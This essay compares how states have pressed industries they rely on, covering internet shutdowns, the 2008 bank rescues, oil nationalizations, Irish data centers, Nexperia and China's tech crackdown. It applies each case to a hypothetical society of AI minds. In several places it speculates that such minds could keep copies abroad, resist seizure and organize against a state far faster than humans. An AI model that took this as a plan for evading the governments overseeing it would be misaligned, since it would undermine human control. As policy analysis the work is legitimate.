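No state has ever cut off a digital society, but many have cut off their own populations from the internet, despite considerable harm to themselves. *Rising repression meets global resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), a report for the anti-shutdown campaign group Access Now, documented at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before. The count includes blocks on single platforms and a few shutdowns caused by hackers or armed groups. Myanmar had 95 shutdowns and India had 65. Across all countries, 125 shutdowns happened during armed conflict and 64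 during protests or political instability.

According to Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026), 70.8% of shutdowns lasted a day or less and 95.4% ended within 30 days. Regional shutdowns last longer on average than national ones, which Internet Society attributes to the smaller damage they do to a country's economy and reputation. This fits the argument that states find limited cuts easier to sustain. However, *Deliberately forgotten* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports that the number of shutdowns with no end date rises each year.

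Senior officials can often order a shutdown without a vote. In India, the home secretary of the central government or of a state holds this power (Singh 2026, *Explained*). The order must be public, it can last no more than 15 days, and a committee must review it within five days. In October 2026 the authorities suspended mobile internet for 24 hours within four kilometers of a protest site in Delhi. As in the Texas pause, officials can act overnight, and India's time limit makes it easier to order a cut they would hesitate to make permanent.

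#### What shutdowns cost

Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* estimates that 212 major shutdowns in 28 countries cost $19.7 billion, including $11.9 billion in Russia. Top10VPN reviews tools for getting around blocks, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It confirms how long each shutdown lasted and how far it reached, then estimates the damage with a calculator from the monitoring group NetBlocks, which uses economic indicators from the World Bank and other bodies. Some of the inputs are rough. For example, Russia had slowed many Western-hosted websites until they barely loaded, and Top10VPN counted this as a complete outage of those services, at $3.73 billion.

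Other estimates of the cost of an internet shutdown vary so much that only their general scale is informative. The Internet Society estimates that a one-day shutdown would cost Italy close to $5 million. Estimates for Iran, whose economy is several times smaller, reach $40 million a day or more.

Iran offers the best test of how much economic damage a government will accept to keep a network shut off. It cut off the internet for about 20 days during mass protests in January 2026, then again when the United States and Israel attacked on February 28. SBS (2026) reported that NetBlocks called the second shutdown the longest nationwide outage recorded in any country. An official of Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated the direct cost at $30 million to $40 million a day, and the total, including indirect costs, at $70 million to $80 million a day.

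ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) reaches a similar direct cost by multiplying Iran's daily output, about $1 billion, by the digital economy's 4% share of it. This assumes that a shutdown stops the whole digital sector and harms no other. In Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock*, an industry official puts the cost at only $10 million to $15 million a day, including indirect losses. If the Chamber's figure for direct costs is right, about 108 days of shutdown cost Iran between $3.2 billion and $4.3 billion, or around 1% of a year's output.

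The government also eased the shutdown over time. A domestic network kept some services running, and senior officials had SIM cards that reached the global internet. Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reports that the government, under pressure, extended these cards to some professions. In April, state-backed companies began offering a separate service to selected businesses. University of Melbourne's *Why Iran can’t afford to shut down the internet forever* argues that the government needs its technology sector for both surveillance and the economy, which limits how long it can keep the country offline.

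Ending the shutdown was complicated because several agencies have a say in Iran's internet policy, according to DW. President Masoud Pezeshkian ordered access restored on May 25. Iran International's *Pezeshkian orders internet restoration, IRGC media questions his authority* (2026) reports that a news agency linked to the Revolutionary Guards objected that only the Supreme National Security Council, which had imposed the restrictions, could lift them. A court suspended the presidential body behind the decision, according to SpaceWar, but connections began to return on May 27 anyway. A digital society facing a similarly divided government might doubt that the official it was negotiating with could turn the power back on.

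#### How far the comparison goes

Iran shows that a government can keep up a very expensive internet shutdown for months when it believes its survival is at stake. But most shutdowns directly achieve what the government wants, which is to stop people from communicating, so they are not threats. A government that wanted concessions would have to announce what it was doing and why. Outside India, where the law requires publication, authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest-related shutdowns that Rosson and Anthonio counted for 2025.

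The people who order shutdowns also tend to avoid the worst effects, as Iran's officials did with their SIM cards. Officials whose own ministries ran on a digital society's services would find the effects harder to avoid. Vodafone, which operates phone networks and so has its own reasons to oppose shutdowns, says they often fail to achieve what governments want.

Two of the cases that Rosson and Anthonio describe come closer to bargaining. In one, Nepal told social media platforms to register with the government, and on September 4, 2025 it blocked 26 that had not. The ban set off protests that grew to include anger about corruption, and security forces killed more than 75 people. The government lifted the ban after four days, and the prime minister resigned soon after. The threat was genuine, but the government could not sustain the ban once its own citizens turned against it.

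Thailand twice cut off electricity, phone lines and internet service to areas in Myanmar just across the border, where criminal groups run online scams from large compounds. The scam centers switched to their own generators and Starlink satellite internet, and sold electricity to their neighbors at a high markup. Thailand had shown that it would cut the power, but operators who could generate their own had little reason to give in.

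## How states have fared against industries they depended on

Thailand could cut off the scam centers with little harm to itself because it did not need them. A government facing a digital society would more likely need the society's taxes or services and still want to set terms for it. Governments have often been in that position with ordinary industries, though both sides then thought at human speed. Five cases show how much the outcomes can vary: the bank rescues of 2008, the oil nationalizations of the 1970s, Ireland's data centers, the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, and China's campaign against its own technology companies.

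### The bank rescues of 2008

The financial crisis comes close to a controlled comparison, because two governments made the same demand of similar firms in the same month. The United States and Britain both needed banks to keep lending, and both wanted healthy banks to accept public capital along with the failing ones. Otherwise, taking the money would be an admission of failure. Healthy banks had little reason to agree, since accepting the capital meant paying dividends and limiting executives' bonuses.

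On October 13, 2008, the American Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, called the heads of nine large banks to Washington and told them that if they refused government capital, their regulators would make them take it. All nine signed that day. In Britain, HSBC declined the government's money, and the plan to recapitalize the whole industry collapsed. The British government bought shares only in banks that could not raise capital elsewhere.

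Culpepper and Reinke (2014), in *Structural power and bank bailouts*, trace the difference between the American and British bailouts to where the banks earned their income. No healthy American bank could credibly defy its regulators, because its future depended on the American market. HSBC could do so more credibly because it earned most of its revenue outside Britain. Culpepper and Reinke conclude that the American bailout showed how vulnerable the banks were, although many people take it as proof that banks ran the government. Because the healthy banks took part, American taxpayers shared in some of the gains when the industry recovered.

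The bank's choice can be put as an inequality. Suppose it earns a fraction m of its profits in one country, regulators there can reduce those profits by a fraction d, and the government's terms would cost it a fraction c of all its profits. It does better to accept if

m × d > c.

If d is 10% and c is 3%, a bank with 80% of its profits in the country would lose 8% by refusing, so it would accept. A bank with 20% there would lose only 2%, so it would refuse.

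For a digital society, m could be the share of its computing in the state's territory. A society with 80% of its chips in one country would then resemble the American banks, even if it had no human customers there. The value of d could be much higher, because a state can shut down a data center completely, while regulators seldom close a sound bank. If d were 100%, the bank with 20% of its profits in the country would have accepted too. But the bankers believed Paulson partly because a regulator can make life difficult for a bank with very little harm to itself, whereas a total cut-off would do great harm to a state that depended on the society.

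Woll (2016) compares negotiations over bank rescues in the United States and Europe and argues that differences in lobbying do not explain the results. In her view, finance is most powerful when banks collectively do nothing. If they fail to organize a rescue of their own, the government has to take on the rescue because it cannot let the system collapse.

Culpepper and Reinke explain whether a government can force a particular healthy bank to take part in a bailout, while Woll explains why governments so often pay when banks collectively do nothing. Paulson partly overcame this collective inaction by putting nine bankers in one room. A state might find that harder with a digital society of a million independent firms, since no firm could sign for the others. Lindblom makes a similar point when he argues that businesses can punish a policy without coordinating.

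HSBC remained subject to British law after its victory. Over the following years, better-staffed regulators and angry voters helped Britain make banks hold more capital despite their objections. In 2015, however, HSBC announced that it was considering moving its headquarters abroad. That summer the government announced cuts to a tax on banks, and the next year HSBC decided to stay in London. The timing does not prove that HSBC's threat to leave caused the tax cut, but making a credible threat did not hurt the bank.

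### Oil concessions and the obsolescing bargain

Oil is the best-known case of foreign companies running a country's vital industry. In the first half of the twentieth century, American and British companies held concessions, contracts that gave them exclusive rights to look for oil across large parts of the Middle East. The host governments had jurisdiction, but the companies had the engineers, the tankers and the customers.

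In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how bargaining power shifts from a foreign company to its host state, a theory known as the "obsolescing bargain". Before the company invests, it can choose among countries, so hosts have to offer it good terms. According to *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004), once the company has built wells and pipelines that it cannot take away, the host can use them as leverage to raise taxes, demand a share of ownership or take over the whole business. Local people also learn the trade, so the host needs the company less each year.

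In a hypothetical case, a company can spend $100 million drilling a well that will bring in $30 million a year for ten years and cost $10 million a year to run. Ignoring interest, the company will not drill if it expects to pay more than $10 million a year in tax, because it would not recover the $100 million. Once it has drilled, it does better to keep operating at any tax below $20 million a year, so the government can then raise the tax from $10 million to almost $20 million without driving the company out.

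Sunk capital cannot fully explain the nationalizations of the early 1970s, though they seemed to prove Vernon right. Oil-exporting countries took shares in the companies' operations, and many later took full ownership, while the world oil price roughly quadrupled. Iran had nationalized its oil in 1951, when its wells and refineries were just as hard to move. But Britain organized a boycott, the companies pumped more oil in neighboring countries, and in 1953 American and British agents helped overthrow Iran's prime minister. By the 1970s the exporting countries were acting together through OPEC, and the companies had few other places to get oil.

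Companies also found ways to protect themselves. Eden and colleagues describe two American copper companies that Chile nationalized in 1971. Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside Chile beforehand, and it recovered nearly the full value of its investment. Anaconda had no such alliances and recovered nothing. In Canada, foreign oil companies defeated a national energy policy by winning American government support, moving their rigs out and canceling new investment.

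Outside mining and oil, host states rarely gained power over foreign companies once they had invested. A manufacturer that keeps bringing in new technology gives the host a reason to treat it well, because the next investment is worth more to the host than the last one. In Mexico's car industry, the government was strongest when foreign carmakers were trying to enter, and it lost power as they built ties with local suppliers and dealers.

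#### What ownership did not bring

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares this history with the "sovereign AI" that technology companies now sell to governments. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company answered disputes over money with royalty formulas. This turned the argument over who should control the oil into one about calculations, which the company's accountants understood better than anyone else. The written terms of the 1970s contracts favored the producing countries, but the paper quotes a warning from the period that a country unable to scrutinize the companies' operations might never exercise "more than token authority" over them.

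Many countries still depended on foreign experts after nationalization. Local workers had learned to operate particular suppliers' machines, while research and design stayed abroad. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the governments gained formal authority faster than real authority. Yew and colleagues see a risk of similar dependence in AI. Nvidia has trained over 100,000 developers in India, for example, but training tied to one company's tools can deepen dependence on that company.

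Their remedy is to measure how much technology a host state absorbs. Saudi Arabia's national oil company, Aramco, already scores its suppliers on local training, research and salaries. A slow state could apply a similar test to a digital society by counting the officials who could restart a data center and run a hospital's records on it without the society's help. If there are none, seizing the data center would give the state little more than the power to keep it switched off.

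Yew and colleagues acknowledge a limit to their comparison with oil. Companies had to go where the oil was, whereas AI suppliers present their product as something any country can "grow". A digital society could likewise compare electricity in many countries before choosing where to settle.

### Whether short-lived chips weaken the bargain

Vernon's theory depends on capital that stays valuable for a long time and cannot be moved, and data centers fit it only in part. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that chips and other computing equipment make up the large majority of the cost of building a data center, and that owners replace chips and servers every three to six years.

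Suppose that a mine and a data center each cost 100 units. The mine loses value evenly over 30 years. In the data center, chips worth 80 units last five years, and the building and grid connection, worth 20, last twenty. If nobody invests any more, this is what a government could seize:

| Years after opening | Value left in the mine | Value left in the data center |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 83 |
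| 3 | 90 | 49 |
| 5 | 83 | 15 |

A government that breaks its promises to a mine's owner in year five captures most of what the owner spent. If it does the same to a data center's owner, it captures mainly an aging building with a grid connection, because the chips have largely worn out. The government's power over the owner therefore rises whenever new chips arrive and falls as they wear out, and the owner can renegotiate before each replacement. The owner might also ship the chips abroad, unless officials block the shipment.

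Short-lived chips weaken the bargain Vernon described, but they also move some of the host's leverage to an earlier stage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center in ten countries and found that delay was the most expensive problem they considered. A year's delay in the United States costs the owner about $550 million over the life of the site, or 5.5% of its value, while losing typical state tax incentives costs $338 million. A state that could connect the site a year sooner might therefore withdraw the incentives and still leave the owner about $212 million better off. The figures rest largely on public data and many contestable assumptions, but they suggest that governments able to offer quick connections don't need to offer much else. As in Mexico's car industry, the host may have the most leverage while the investor is waiting to enter.

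Fast growth would push a digital society further in the same direction. If its capital doubles every month, what it had six months ago is only 1.6% of what it has now, and it adds that much again in about 16 hours. If a host waits for sunk capital to accumulate before raising its demands, that capital will always be small compared with what the society is about to build. The society's next site would be worth far more to both it and the host than its old ones. The host's price for that site would depend on whether another country could offer an equally good one.

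### Ireland: taxes and electricity from the same companies

Ireland shows how a small, rich state acts when it relies heavily on foreign technology companies and runs short of something they need. In 2024, corporation tax brought in about €28 billion, excluding a large payment of back taxes by Apple. That was close to 30% of the country's tax revenue. Ten companies, most of them run from abroad, paid more than half of the corporation tax, or about 15% of all tax revenue.

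Dependence on an industry can lead a government to resist collecting money from it. In 2016 the European Commission found that Apple had received illegal tax advantages from Ireland and ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion from the company. Ireland fought the order in court for eight years and lost in 2024. Officials were defending the country's reputation with other companies that might invest there, which they evidently valued more than the one-time payment.

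Electricity gave Ireland a stronger position. The national statistics office, the CSO, reported in July 2026 that data centers used 23% of the country's metered electricity in 2025, up from 5% in 2015. Urban households used 18%. Data centers accounted for about three-quarters of the growth in Irish electricity use over the decade, based on the CSO's yearly figures. The CSO identifies data centers partly by searching for known operators' names, so its figures for them are estimates.

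In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told grid companies to judge new data centers by their location, their ability to generate their own power and willingness to reduce demand when supply was short. New connections around Dublin largely stopped. In December 2025 the regulator set out a permanent policy. A large new data center must provide generation or storage to match its demand, and over time must match most of its yearly use with new renewable electricity from Ireland.

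The growth in data centers' consumption slowed after 2021, although the statistics cannot show how much the rules had to do with it:

| Year | Data centers' use (gigawatt-hours) | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4,012 | 32% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 31% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 20% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 10% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 10% |

Even so, consumption nearly doubled in the four years after the regulator acted, because companies that already had connection agreements could keep expanding. Ireland had made those agreements before it knew it would want to restrict them. A slow state might make the same mistake with a digital society. If the society's consumption doubled every month, it could grow 4,096-fold in a year under existing agreements, provided they were large enough.

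The new policy also makes data centers harder to shut down, since they would have their own power plants. Ireland wants the plants to supply the grid too, which gives the grid operator some say over them. But a state that solves a power shortage by asking data centers to generate their own electricity may be giving up leverage it will want later.

The Irish case is an imperfect model because the country's tax revenue depends only loosely on its data centers. Much of that revenue comes from patents and other rights that companies hold in Ireland and could move elsewhere without moving any servers. A digital society whose workers and customers all lived on the chips would be less free to keep its profits in one country and its machines in another.

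### Nexperia: one company, two governments

The Nexperia dispute shows what can happen when a state seizes a company that has some of its essential machinery in another country. Nexperia, which makes chips for cars, is based in the Netherlands but has belonged to the Chinese company Wingtech since 2018. In late September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia on national security grounds, and in October an Amsterdam court suspended its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, the Chinese founder of Wingtech.

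China answered in October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that Honda and other manufacturers had to halt production of some cars. Beijing lifted the block after the American and Chinese presidents met late that month. In November, less than two months after intervening, the Dutch government gave up its control as a "show of goodwill".

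Although the ministry had backed down, the Dutch court ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management in February 2026. Evertiq's *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia governance* (2026) notes that Zhang remained suspended and that Wingtech, which still owned Nexperia, could not vote its shares because the voting rights stayed under independent administration.

The Dutch headquarters could not command the Chinese plant either. Each blamed the other for disrupting production. The plant complained that headquarters had stopped sending it wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, and headquarters replied that the plant was ignoring its instructions.

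By autumn 2026 the legal owner and the practical owner were fighting in both Chinese and Dutch courts. Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia's China Assets Amid Control Battle* (2026) reported on September 1 that a court in Dongguan had frozen 2.1 billion yuan (about $300 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and a Dutch equipment maker. In early November Nexperia sought damages from Wingtech in a Dutch court. Wingtech already had a separate claim in China that it valued at about €1 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nexperia Says It Seeks Damages From Wingtech, Founder in Dutch Court* (2026).

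On November 11 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech maintains that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Investors seem to expect the company to suffer anyway. Its shares had lost more than 70% of their value during the year, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

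The Dutch government had jurisdiction over Nexperia's headquarters, but China controlled the plant and could stop production. When it did, this hurt carmakers in countries that had no part in the dispute. A state that seized a digital society's data centers might likewise find that another government controlled the spare parts or the network links. Unlike Nexperia, however, a digital society could keep complete copies of its minds on both sides of the border, so neither half would have to wait for supplies from the other.

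### China's campaign against its own technology companies

Between late 2020 and 2022, the Chinese government imposed heavy losses on an industry that employed millions of Chinese people and ran much of the country's commerce. The case is useful because the government accepted those losses and the companies gave in.

In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin. Ant had expected to raise more than $34 billion. Its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized financial regulators in a speech less than two weeks earlier. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba, the online retailer that Ma also founded, 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. That July they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi, days after the company listed its shares in New York. The same month they banned for-profit tutoring of children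 in school subjects and stopped approving new video games for about nine months.

The Chinese state obtained nearly everything it demanded from the technology companies. Alibaba accepted its fine and promised to comply. Ant reorganized its business under closer supervision, and Jack Ma gave up control of it. Didi left the New York Stock Exchange. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value.

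The government then began to relent. In March 2022, with share prices falling and the economy weakening, a vice-premier promised support for the industry. Regulators resumed approving games the next month. In 2023 they fined Ant about 7 billion yuan and said they had dealt with most of the problems at the large platforms. President Xi Jinping met Ma and other business leaders in February 2025 and encouraged them to invest. The campaign probably reduced growth and employment in China, but pandemic lockdowns and a property slump hit the economy in the same years, and nobody can cleanly separate the effects.

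Chinese technology companies such as Alibaba and Ant had almost nowhere else to go, because their users, staff, licences and most of their founders were in China. Alibaba couldn't relocate the way bitcoin miners could after the 2021 mining ban, because its business depended on several hundred million shoppers in China. The government also had substitutes for these companies. If Ant had failed, customers could have paid through Tencent, its main rival.

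Chinese officials could personally frighten the leaders of companies such as Ant, but they might not be able to do this to digital minds that have copies elsewhere. The officials also still ran their own ministries and police. A government whose inspectors relied on Ant for servers and legal advice might never have started a crackdown on the company.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the state controlled | What it depended on | What it obtained |
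|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2008 | Access to the American market; bank regulation | Banks' lending | Capital terms accepted by all nine banks |
| Britain, 2008 | Bank regulation at home | Banks' lending | Terms for weak banks; refusal by HSBC |
| Oil exporters, 1970s | Oilfields and the companies' fixed equipment | Foreign expertise, tankers and buyers | Ownership and much more revenue; less control over operations |
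| Ireland, from 2021 | Grid connections | Corporation tax from a few companies | Stricter terms for new sites; continued growth at old ones |
| Netherlands, from 2025 | Nexperia's headquarters and voting rights | The plant in China; car chips | Control of the Dutch half only |
| China, 2020 to 2022 | Licences, listings, app stores and the founders' safety | Jobs, growth and online commerce | Compliance, at a cost that it later tried to reduce |

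A state's size by itself explains little about how it fared. Several of the countries that nationalized their oil were small and poor, while Britain had one of the world's largest economies when HSBC refused its offer. The British government did get its way with the weak banks that same month. Large states do have large markets, which helps them with companies that need customers.

The company's need for the market explains the cases of the banks and China, but not oil. The foreign oil companies needed the oilfields in Kuwait and Iraq, but sold very little of their oil to people there. A broader explanation works better, which is that a state does well when it controls something the company needs and cannot get on similar terms elsewhere, whether that is customers, oil or a grid connection. For a digital society, it would be chips and power.

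A company's ability to leave is then largely the same explanation from the company's side. It explains why Iran in 1951 fared differently from the exporters of the 1970s, while the age and immobility of the wells do not explain this. It also fits Ireland, where companies could move their patents more easily than a data center and the government has been much more cautious about taxes than about limiting grid connections.

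Two other factors mattered that neither explanation covers: whether the state could do without the company or run the business itself, and whether a foreign government retaliated. Oil exporters that could do neither still depended on the companies after they had won, and Britain had to rescue its weak banks even as it dictated terms to them. Nexperia's owner would have had few good options on its own, but China could respond with an export ban. Canada's oil companies and the British company in Iran also had government backing. A digital society would be in a weaker position if no state took its side, though with enough money it could probably find one that would.

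Five famous cases can't show how often states succeed. Disputes that end in a quiet concession attract less attention than nationalizations, so dependence may restrain states more than these examples suggest. The cases also provide little direct evidence about cut-offs. Singh and Reuel count the threat to disconnect AI companies from the grid among the most powerful restrictions available to a state, but none of these governments turned off an industry's electricity. They worked through licences, courts, taxes and the people in charge, which let them press hard without stopping the service they relied on. A state that could put pressure on a digital society only through its power supply would lack those milder methods.

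In cases like these, digital speed would mostly hurt the state. Paulson's plan worked partly because nine bankers had only an afternoon to respond. Digital minds running 1,000 times faster would experience four hours as more than five months. The oil exporters took about 20 years to get from Iran's defeat in 1953 to their joint success in 1973. At the same speed-up, digital minds trying to organize against a state could have that much time to learn from a failure in about a calendar week.
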